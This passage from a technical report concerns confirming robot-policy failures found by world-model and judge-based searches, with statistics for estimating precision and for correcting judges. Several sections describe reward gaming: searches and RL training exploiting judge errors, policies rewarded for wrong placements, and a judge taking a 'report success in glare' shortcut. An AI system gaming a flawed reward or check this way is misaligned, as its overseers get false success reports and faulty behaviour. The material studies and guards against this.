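Reviewers can reject a generated finding if the video shows an impossible event. A plausible video could still be wrong, so confirming a finding requires running the policy from the same starting conditions on a real robot or in a trusted physics simulator. Several recent studies make such comparisons, and their results differ on whether world models overestimate or underestimate success rates. In the Veo study, people scored eight-second generated rollouts, and the researchers compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials.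 The world model ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates, so a failure search in such a model would collect false findings.

Other world models make tasks too easy, so a search in them would miss real failures. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares human labels of generated videos with the true outcomes in a physics simulator, for 240 action sequences from four policies. Earlier world models often showed a completed task after a grasp that had failed. Their success rates were off by 12.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.1 for the paper's own model. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also reports better performance in generated video than on the real robot, though with only five real rollouts for each task and policy.

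Accurate average success rates do not make individual findings reliable. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between generated and real evaluations, but a correlation across policies can be high even if the generated rollouts fail in the wrong scenes. Zhang and colleagues tested this with seven world models and 20 simulated two-armed tasks. They recorded the type of each failure and the stage at which it happened. They also chose 60 pairs of similar scenes where a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points between the two scenes. As a baseline, they ran the physics simulator a second time. The table gives the best result from any of the seven world models on each measure.

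| Measure | Best world model | Simulator run again |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of policies' success rates | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Correlation of how often policies fail at each stage | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Correct direction of change when an object moves | 69% | 100% |
| Correct direction when it turns | 59% | 95% |
| Correct direction when its size changes | 76% | 100% |

The last three rows matter most for a scenario search, which looks for changes that make a policy fail. In one pair, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced the policy's success rate in the real simulator from 100% to zero. Four world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 points. The test did not vary lighting or camera position.

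Tseng and colleagues made the comparison with a real robot clearing a table. They ran seven policies from 36 or 37 matched starting conditions each and checked whether each generated rollout ended in the same kind of failure as its real counterpart. Their world model matched the real outcomes more often than three earlier ones. It also has a useful safeguard that stops a rollout if the commands the model infers from its own images differ too much from the actual commands. A tester should count a stopped rollout as unresolved. The safeguard would probably miss an object that appears from nowhere, because the arm in the video would still be following its commands.

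A search can also exploit the world model itself. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a world model may misrank a controller that exploits a flaw in the generated video. A scenario search could similarly move towards scenes where the generated video is wrong. *StressDream* (2026) deliberately steers a world model towards failures described in text. Its videos show what might go wrong, so a tester should treat them as suggestions for real trials and leave them out of any failure count.

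In the Veo study, the researchers recreated some findings with real props, and the real robot behaved as the video had predicted. In one, it touched a person's hand while reaching for a block. In another, it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors. But the paper presents these as examples and does not give the share of generated findings that proved real, so they provide no estimate of precision.

### Estimating the total from a random sample

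Suppose that a search in an ordinary simulator returns 200 findings. Reviewers label 50 of them, chosen at random, and confirm 11. The estimated precision is 22%, or 44 real failures in all. A different random 50 would have given a somewhat different number, and the Wilson interval shows how far off the estimate could be. For an observed share p̂ among n reviewed findings, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

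where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here the limits are about 13% and 35%, or roughly 26 to 70 real failures among the 200. The formula assumes that the 50 came from a very large collection. Since they make up a quarter of all the findings, the true uncertainty is a little smaller, and a standard adjustment gives 27 to 67.

The sample has to be random. If reviewers take the first 50 findings, they will mostly see scenes from before the search settled on glare, and the estimated precision will be too high. Taking the 50 findings with the highest scores could easily make the estimate too low.

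Undecidable cases widen the range. If 6 of the 39 unconfirmed findings are undecidable, the share of real findings lies between 11 in 50 and 17 in 50, or 44 to 68 real failures before allowing for sampling error. Leaving out the six gives 11 in 44, or 25%, but this assumes that unclear findings are real as often as clear ones. That assumption is risky because a finding may be unclear due to the same glare that caused a false alarm.

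### Sampling by suspected cause

Suppose there are 165 findings in glare, 30 with awkward placements and 5 in ordinary scenes. A random sample of 50 would contain only one or two ordinary scenes, and reviewers would spend most of their time on glare. If the tester can use the recorded lamp and bowl positions to sort the findings by suspected cause, reviewers can sample each group separately.

| Suspected cause | Findings | Reviewed | Confirmed | Estimated real failures |
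|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 165 | 30 | 2 | 11 |
| Awkward placement | 30 | 15 | 14 | 28 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 200 | 50 | 19 | 42 |

Reviewers confirmed 19 of the 50, or 38%. Applying that share to all 200 findings would give 76 real failures, which is far too high because the sample contains half of the awkward placements but less than a fifth of the glare scenes. Weighting corrects for this by counting each reviewed glare finding as 5.5 findings, each awkward placement as two, and each ordinary scene as one. The weighted total is 11 + 28 + 3 = 42 real failures, close to the 43 implied by each group's precision in the earlier three-group example.

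Combining the groups' Wilson intervals gives a range of about 33 to 63, somewhat narrower than the 27 to 67 from the same number of random reviews. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the glare group, so further reviews should go there. If the tester suspects the wrong cause for some findings and puts them in the wrong group, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased, as long as the tester forms the groups before seeing any labels and samples randomly within each one.

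### Correction by precision

Multiplying the number of findings by their precision gives the expected number of real ones, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* does with attack success rates. The precision has to come from the search's own findings. In randomly drawn scenes, the judge from the three-group example detects 80% of failures and flags 2.6% of successes. With the same error rates on a benchmark with FailBench's 54% share of failures, its precision would be 97%. That figure would predict 195 real failures among the 200 findings, but there are 44. It is too high because the benchmark's developers chose its share of failures and the search has raised the judge's false-alarm rate.

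Precision doesn't measure misses, since it uses only flagged rollouts. A judge with a precision of 22% could miss ten real failures or ten thousand. To estimate the misses, reviewers also have to sample rollouts that the judge passed. At the flag rates in the three-group example, 200 findings split in this way would take about 440 rollouts, of which the judge would pass 240. If reviewers labelled 50 of those and found two failures, the estimate would be about 10 missed failures, with a wide Wilson interval of about 3 to 32.

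*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case from a different field, AI agents that handle customers' transactions. In one batch, people found 23 defects but the judge flagged nothing, so its precision could not be calculated.

### Findings that share one cause

Even at a precision of 6.6%, several findings together may seem likely to include a real failure. If each of ten findings has an independent 6.6% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is

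$$1-(1-0.066)^{10}\approx 49\%$$

But if all ten videos contain the same shadow, the findings may be all real or all false, in which case the chance that at least one is real is still 6.6%. If the findings have three separate causes, and those that share a cause are all real or all false, the chance is about 18%.

Whether shared causes affect the interval also depends on what the tester wants to know. A random sample of the 200 findings gives a valid interval for those 200, even if many of them share a cause. It does not show what share of findings would be real in the next run of the same search, because that run may settle on a different shadow. The tester needs several runs to estimate that share.

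A *cluster bootstrap* accounts for related findings by resampling whole groups instead of single items. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of automated reviews of scientific papers, used one because judgments about the same paper are related. The researchers drew 82 papers with replacement, recalculated the estimate, and repeated this 10,000 times to get an interval. A robot tester could resample whole search runs, but three or four would be too few for a reliable interval.

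### Correction by detection and false-alarm rates

Instead of starting from the findings, a tester can start from the share of all rollouts that the judge flags. Call this share q. With failure rate π, detection rate t and false-alarm rate f, as before, q = πt + (1 − π)f. Solving for π gives

$$\pi=\frac{q-f}{t-f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. The correction estimates all of the policy's failures, including those the judge missed. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the labelled rollouts can contain a different share of failures from the rollouts under test, provided the judge's two error rates are the same in both.

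A scenario search breaks that condition. In the example, the judge flagged 200 of 440 rollouts, or 45.5%. With the 2.6% false-alarm rate from random scenes, the formula gives a failure rate of 55%, or about 244 failures, but the true number is about 54. The search spent most of its rollouts in glare, which raised the false-alarm rate to about 40.5%. With that rate, the formula gives 55 failures.

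The formula also becomes unstable when the judge can barely tell failures from successes. In glare, the judge flags 80% of failures and 60% of successes, so the denominator is only 0.2. If the tester measures the false-alarm rate as 58% instead of 60%, the estimated failure rate in glare rises from 5% to 14%. At 62% it becomes negative, and the usual practice is to report zero. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the estimate, which in the notation used here is

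$$\frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n}+(1-\pi)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_0}+\pi^2\,\dfrac{t(1-t)}{m_1}}{(t-f)^2}$$

where n is the number of rollouts under test, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled successes and failures. With 270 rollouts in glare, 200 known successes and 100 known failures, the 95% interval extends about 43 percentage points either side of the estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise warns against using the correction indiscriminately with weak judges.

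A tester who can get human labels may do better to estimate the failure rate from those labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when adding a judge helps, assuming unlimited verdicts from the judge and the same number of human labels either way. A judge that is equally accurate on failures and successes never helps if its accuracy is below 85%. At 90% accuracy it helps only if the failure rate is between 17% and 83%, and at 95% only between about 6% and 94%. For a good policy that fails in 5% of rollouts, labelling random rollouts would therefore be better than correcting the verdicts of even a 95% accurate judge.

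### Combining judge scores and labels

*Prediction-powered inference*, a more recent method, takes the judge's average verdict on all rollouts and adds the average difference between human labels and judge verdicts (human minus judge) on a labelled sample. Suppose the judge flags 45.5% of the 440 rollouts. If reviewers label a random sample of 100 and find 12 failures, while the judge flagged 45 of the same 100, the difference is −33 percentage points and the corrected failure rate is 12.5%.

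Lee and colleagues compare what different corrections assume. The table puts their comparison in terms of a robot search.

| Correction | What must be the same in the labelled sample and the search | Covers missed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of flagged rollouts that are real failures | no |
| Rogan and Gladen | detection rate and false-alarm rate | yes |
| Prediction-powered inference | average gap between label and verdict | yes |

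Labels from a random sample of the search's own rollouts meet all three conditions on average, but labels from a benchmark or an earlier policy may meet none.

Combining human labels with the judge's verdicts can still be worse than using the labels alone. In the example, the judge is wrong so often that plain prediction-powered inference would need about two and a half times as many labels as a count of human-labelled failures to reach the same precision. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by weighting the judge's verdicts according to how informative they are. With the best weight, about 0.17 here, the judge saves roughly 7% of the labels. The method helps more when the judge is accurate, but a search that exploits its judge produces the rollouts on which that judge is least informative.

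### Reporting and comparing searches

A report should give enough numbers for a reader to repeat these calculations. It should list how many rollouts the search used, how many findings it returned, and how many findings the reviewers confirmed, rejected or could not decide on. It should also describe how the tester chose the sample, what the reviewers could see, and how many distinct causes they identified among the confirmed failures. The figures below are invented and describe two searches with the same policy and budget.

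| | Search A | Search B |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 440 | 440 |
| Findings | 200 | 80 |
| Reviewed, at random | 50 | 50 |
| Confirmed | 11 | 35 |
| Rejected | 39 | 15 |
| Undecidable | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated real failures | 44 | 56 |
| 95% interval | 27 to 67 | 49 to 62 |
| Distinct causes among confirmed failures | 5 | 3 |

Search A returned two and a half times as many findings, but search B probably found more real failures. The intervals overlap, so the reviews do not prove B is ahead, but they rule out A's apparent lead of 120. Reviewers also waste less time on B's findings, because one in every 1.4 is a real failure, compared with one in 4.5 of A's. A tester who wants variety might still prefer A, because its 11 confirmed failures had five causes and B's 35 had only three.

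The order changed only because reviewers measured precision separately for each search. Applying one precision to both would have left A ahead by the same ratio. Using the same two error rates for both searches in the Rogan and Gladen formula would also have kept the order, because a higher flag rate always gives a higher failure rate when t is greater than f. The number of rollouts also has to appear next to the findings, because a search that runs twice as long will usually return more of them, real or not.

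## Correcting the judge and searching again

Every finding that reviewers reject is a labelled example of the judge's errors. A tester can use these examples to correct the judge and then repeat the search:

1. Run the search and have people review a random sample of the findings.
2. Group the rejected findings by cause and set part of each group aside for testing. Keep all versions of one rollout on the same side of the split, since the judge tends to repeat its error on them.
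3. Add the rest, labelled as successes, to the judge's training data or to the examples in its prompt, together with real failures from the same conditions.
4. Test the corrected judge on the cases set aside and on the clips from the pre-search test, in case the correction has caused errors elsewhere.
5. Search again from a new starting point and review a fresh sample.

Undecidable findings stay out of the third step, because any label for them would be a guess.

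Changing the prompt is quicker than retraining the judge, but video examples make the input much longer. A sentence such as "a shadow may hide the rim of the plate" adds almost nothing to its length. Small changes of wording can alter a judge's verdicts, however, so a changed prompt needs the same tests as a retrained judge.

### One correction in the bowl example

Suppose the correction lowers the false-alarm rate in glare from 60% to 2% and leaves the detection rate at 80%. As in the earlier calculation, the flag rate in glare falls to 5.9%, and the search moves to the awkward placements, where about 98% of its findings are real. In randomly drawn scenes, the correction raises precision only from 62% to 67%, so a tester who looked only at those scenes would think the correction had achieved little.

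The example could also include a fourth group that nobody has noticed. In one scenario out of a thousand, the camera sits so low that the near side of the bowl hides the plate. The policy fails in 4% of these scenes, the same rate as in ordinary ones, but the judge also flags half of the successes as failures. The total flag rate is 51%, which is lower than the rate in glare before the correction but higher than the rate in the awkward placements. The first search therefore settled on glare, but after the correction the low-camera group scores highest. Only 6.3% of the flagged scenes in that group are real failures.

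How soon the tester notices depends on how strongly the second search favors high scores. The table uses the exponential tilt from earlier, where a higher 1/β means a stronger preference.

| | 1/β = 10 | 1/β = 20 | 1/β = 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of low-camera scenes | 6% | 27% | 89% | 100% |
| Precision of findings | 81% | 68% | 14% | 6.3% |

A tester who stopped at 1/β = 10 would measure 81% precision and might well conclude that the judge was fixed. The second search therefore has to be at least as strong as any later search that will rely on the judge.

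### Oracle improvement in software testing

Software testers have used a similar loop on *assertions*, conditions written into a program that should hold whenever it works correctly. In *An Empirical Validation of Oracle Improvement*, Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2019) describe OASIs, a tool based on a method they published in 2016 as *Test Oracle Assessment and Improvement*.

To find false alarms, OASIs replaces the assertion with a branch that the program enters only when the asserted condition is false. A test generator then searches for inputs that reach this branch. For example, if a method computes x − y and the assertion requires the result to differ from x, the generator can find y = 0, where the method correctly returns x and the assertion raises a false alarm.

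To find misses, OASIs inserts a small fault on purpose, a technique called *mutation*, and searches for an input on which the fault changes a variable but not the assertion's result. For example, suppose a method returns the larger of two numbers, and its assertion only requires the result to be at least as large as both. Given −1 and −110, a version with a flipped sign returns 1 instead of −1, and the assertion accepts it.

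Both halves have a counterpart for a robot judge. The pre-search test on known successes checks for false alarms. To check for misses, a tester can load the final frames of a successful rollout, move the bowl off the plate, and see whether the judge reports a failure. But such constructed failures may be easier for the judge to detect than natural ones.

A person corrects the assertion after each report, and OASIs runs again until it finds no more errors. In the first evaluation, one of the researchers made the corrections. On average, the assertions caught 50.1% of inserted faults before the corrections and 98.4% after them, typically after one to three rounds. The work also exposed four real bugs in a widely used mathematics library.

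People who had not built the tool found the task harder. Jahangirova and colleagues asked 39 students and professional developers whether assertions contained a false alarm, a miss or neither, and only 29% of the answers were correct. In a second study, 29 other people each tried to correct one assertion with a false alarm and one with a miss. Those with OASIs removed every error from 67% of the assertions, and those without it did so for 21%.

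All 15 people who used OASIs fixed the false alarm, but only five completely fixed the miss, partly because five others had a version that stopped reporting misses early. While working on the miss, nine of the 15 introduced a new false alarm, and three still had one at the end. Conversely, correcting a judge's false alarms can create misses.

Terragni, Jahangirova and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Improvement of Assertion Oracles*, automated the corrections as well. Their program, GAssert, keeps every error found so far and evolves new assertions, which must raise no false alarm on any known correct case, preferring those with the fewest misses. It stops when OASIs finds no more errors or after 90 minutes.

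To test the results on 34 Java methods, the researchers generated new test cases and faults with different tools. The average share of these unseen faults that the assertions caught rose from 38% to 58%. But for two methods, the typical improved assertion caught every fault used in the correction, while the share of unseen faults it caught fell from 60% to 50% for one and from 74% to 68% for the other. A judge could likewise learn the particular glare scenes in its training set, so the test should include scenes from a new search as well as those set aside from the old one.

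A programmer can also read a corrected assertion and see what it now accepts, whereas retraining a neural network judge on glare may change its verdicts on scenes without glare.

### Corrected reward models

No published study appears to have used the false alarms found by a scenario search to correct a robot judge. The nearest work on robots concerns failures that the judge misses during policy training. Luo and colleagues trained a success classifier for the drawer task on outcome labels from the simulator. The classifier gave wrong-object failures below-average scores, and training a policy on its scores raised success without making those failures more common.

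Two fixes that needed no new labels did not work. One subtracted the score that Robometer gave when the instruction named the wrong drawer, but the difference still ranked wrong-object failures above successes. The other optimized more gently, which only slowed the growth of these failures. For general reward models, the researchers recommend adding training examples in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object.

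Lee and colleagues had already trained RoboReward on similar data: videos of successes paired with instructions that the robot had not followed. *Robometer* (2026), the paper that introduced the reward model of that name, reports that RoboReward still often gave the top grade when the robot handled objects other than the target bowl. A policy trained on those grades often dropped the corn into the dish rack instead of the pot. The failures constructed in advance had not prevented the error that training later reinforced, so there is good reason to collect errors from the optimization itself.

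*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) applies this idea to language models, using the reward model to help find replies that it scores wrongly. In one case, a generated counterexample scores 6.0, while the reply people preferred scores 3.4.

*RARM* (2026), by contrast, uses one successful demonstration and no failures. It compares a rollout with the demonstration and rewards only forward progress that it can match with confidence. This reduces undeserved rewards in training. In a scenario search, the same caution could cause false alarms, because poor light may make the match uncertain and the missing reward would then look like a failure.

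### Real failures in glare

A judge can stop raising false alarms in glare by reporting success whenever it sees glare. Training on the rejected findings encourages this shortcut, because all of them are successes. Adding the confirmed findings from glare helps little, because the original judge flags 57 successes in glare for every 4 real failures.

In software testing, Jahangirova and colleagues warn that an apparent false alarm may be a real bug, and that changing the assertion to accept it would stop the assertion from detecting that bug. Similarly, a reviewer who rejects a real robot failure in glare teaches the judge to miss others like it.

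Accuracy in glare barely reveals the shortcut, because the policy succeeds in 95% of those scenes. A better test uses matched pairs of videos, one of a real success and one of a real failure, with the same lamp, camera and starting positions. The judge passes a pair only if it labels both videos correctly. The table compares three versions of the judge, assuming that each version's errors on the two videos are independent.

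| Judge | Accuracy in glare | Real failures detected | Both videos in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 42% | 80% | 32% |
| Corrected as intended | 97% | 80% | 78% |
| Reports success in all glare | 95% | 0% | 0% |

At a 5% failure rate, collecting 100 natural failures in glare would take about 2,000 rollouts. The policy fails half the time in the awkward placements, so 200 rollouts there give about 100 failures and 100 successes. If some rollouts from the same placement succeed and others fail, the simulator can render one of each under the glare lamp.

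Changing the instruction also turns a success into a failure without changing the light, but it is a weaker test here because a judge doesn't need to see the rim of the plate to tell that the robot did not "put the bowl on the shelf."

General accuracy is still useful for choosing between judges. On three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out rollouts and the performance of policies trained with it. Their comparison ranged from an untrained base model to fully trained ones, so it doesn't show that accuracy would reveal a single remaining error in an otherwise good judge.

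### Training the policy on false failures

The harm from a false finding depends on how the tester uses it. Zhao and colleagues retrained each policy only on its successful rollouts. If the uncorrected judge chose those rollouts in glare, it would pass 38 of every 95 successes and one of every five failures. The policy would lose more than half of its successful examples, but only about 3% of the rollouts it learned from would be failures.

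Reinforcement learning could do more damage because it also makes low-scoring behaviour less common. In scenes where the shadow always causes a false alarm, a correct placement gets no reward. A bowl left beside the plate gets a reward whenever the judge misses the failure, which happens 20% of the time if the judge's usual detection rate holds there. Training would then favour the wrong placement. Luo and colleagues' rule of cancelling the reward when an unnamed object moved also failed because of repeatable false failures. Random false alarms do less harm because a correct placement still gets more reward on average than a wrong one.

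The tester should therefore retrain the policy only on confirmed failures. The rejected findings can then serve as a regression test, since the old policy succeeded in those scenes. If a state check or neutral images show that the retrained policy fails in one of them, it has lost behaviour that was correct.

### When to stop

The tester might stop once a fresh, audited search has a precision whose whole 95% interval lies above, for example, 80%. If reviewers confirm 49 of 50 randomly chosen findings, the Wilson interval runs from about 90% to almost 100%, and the tester can stop. If they confirm 41, it runs from 69% to 90%, and the tester should continue. This rule doesn't measure how many failures the judge misses. In the three-group example, a judge that reports success in all glare also sends the search to the awkward placements and reaches a precision of 98%, so the judge has to pass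 the matched-pair test as well.

Another rule is to stop when a search with a fixed budget finds no new kind of false alarm. OASIs and GAssert use a similar rule that also covers misses. Jahangirova and colleagues acknowledge that OASIs can report no errors when some remain, and they checked the assertions it had cleared by hand. In the bowl example, 1,000 random rollouts have a 62% chance of producing no false alarm from the low camera. Searching over the appearance of known successes uses the budget better because it targets false alarms directly, but the search should start from several points. The tester also has to decide beforehand what counts as a new kind of false alarm, such as whether a shadow from the right differs from one from the left.

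The third option compares costs. If each review costs c, a correction that raises precision from p₀ to p₁ saves money on the next N real failures when

$$N\,c\left(\frac{1}{p_0}-\frac{1}{p_1}\right)>C$$

where C is the cost of the correction. Suppose a review takes three minutes and a correction takes ten hours of labelling, and that each correction brings precision to 98%. Correcting the glare errors, which starts from 6.6%, pays for itself after about 14 real failures. If the second search then has a precision of 81%, another correction pays only after about 1,000, so a tester with a small project should stop. But if later searches push as hard as 1/β = 50, where precision is 14%, the same correction pays after about 34.
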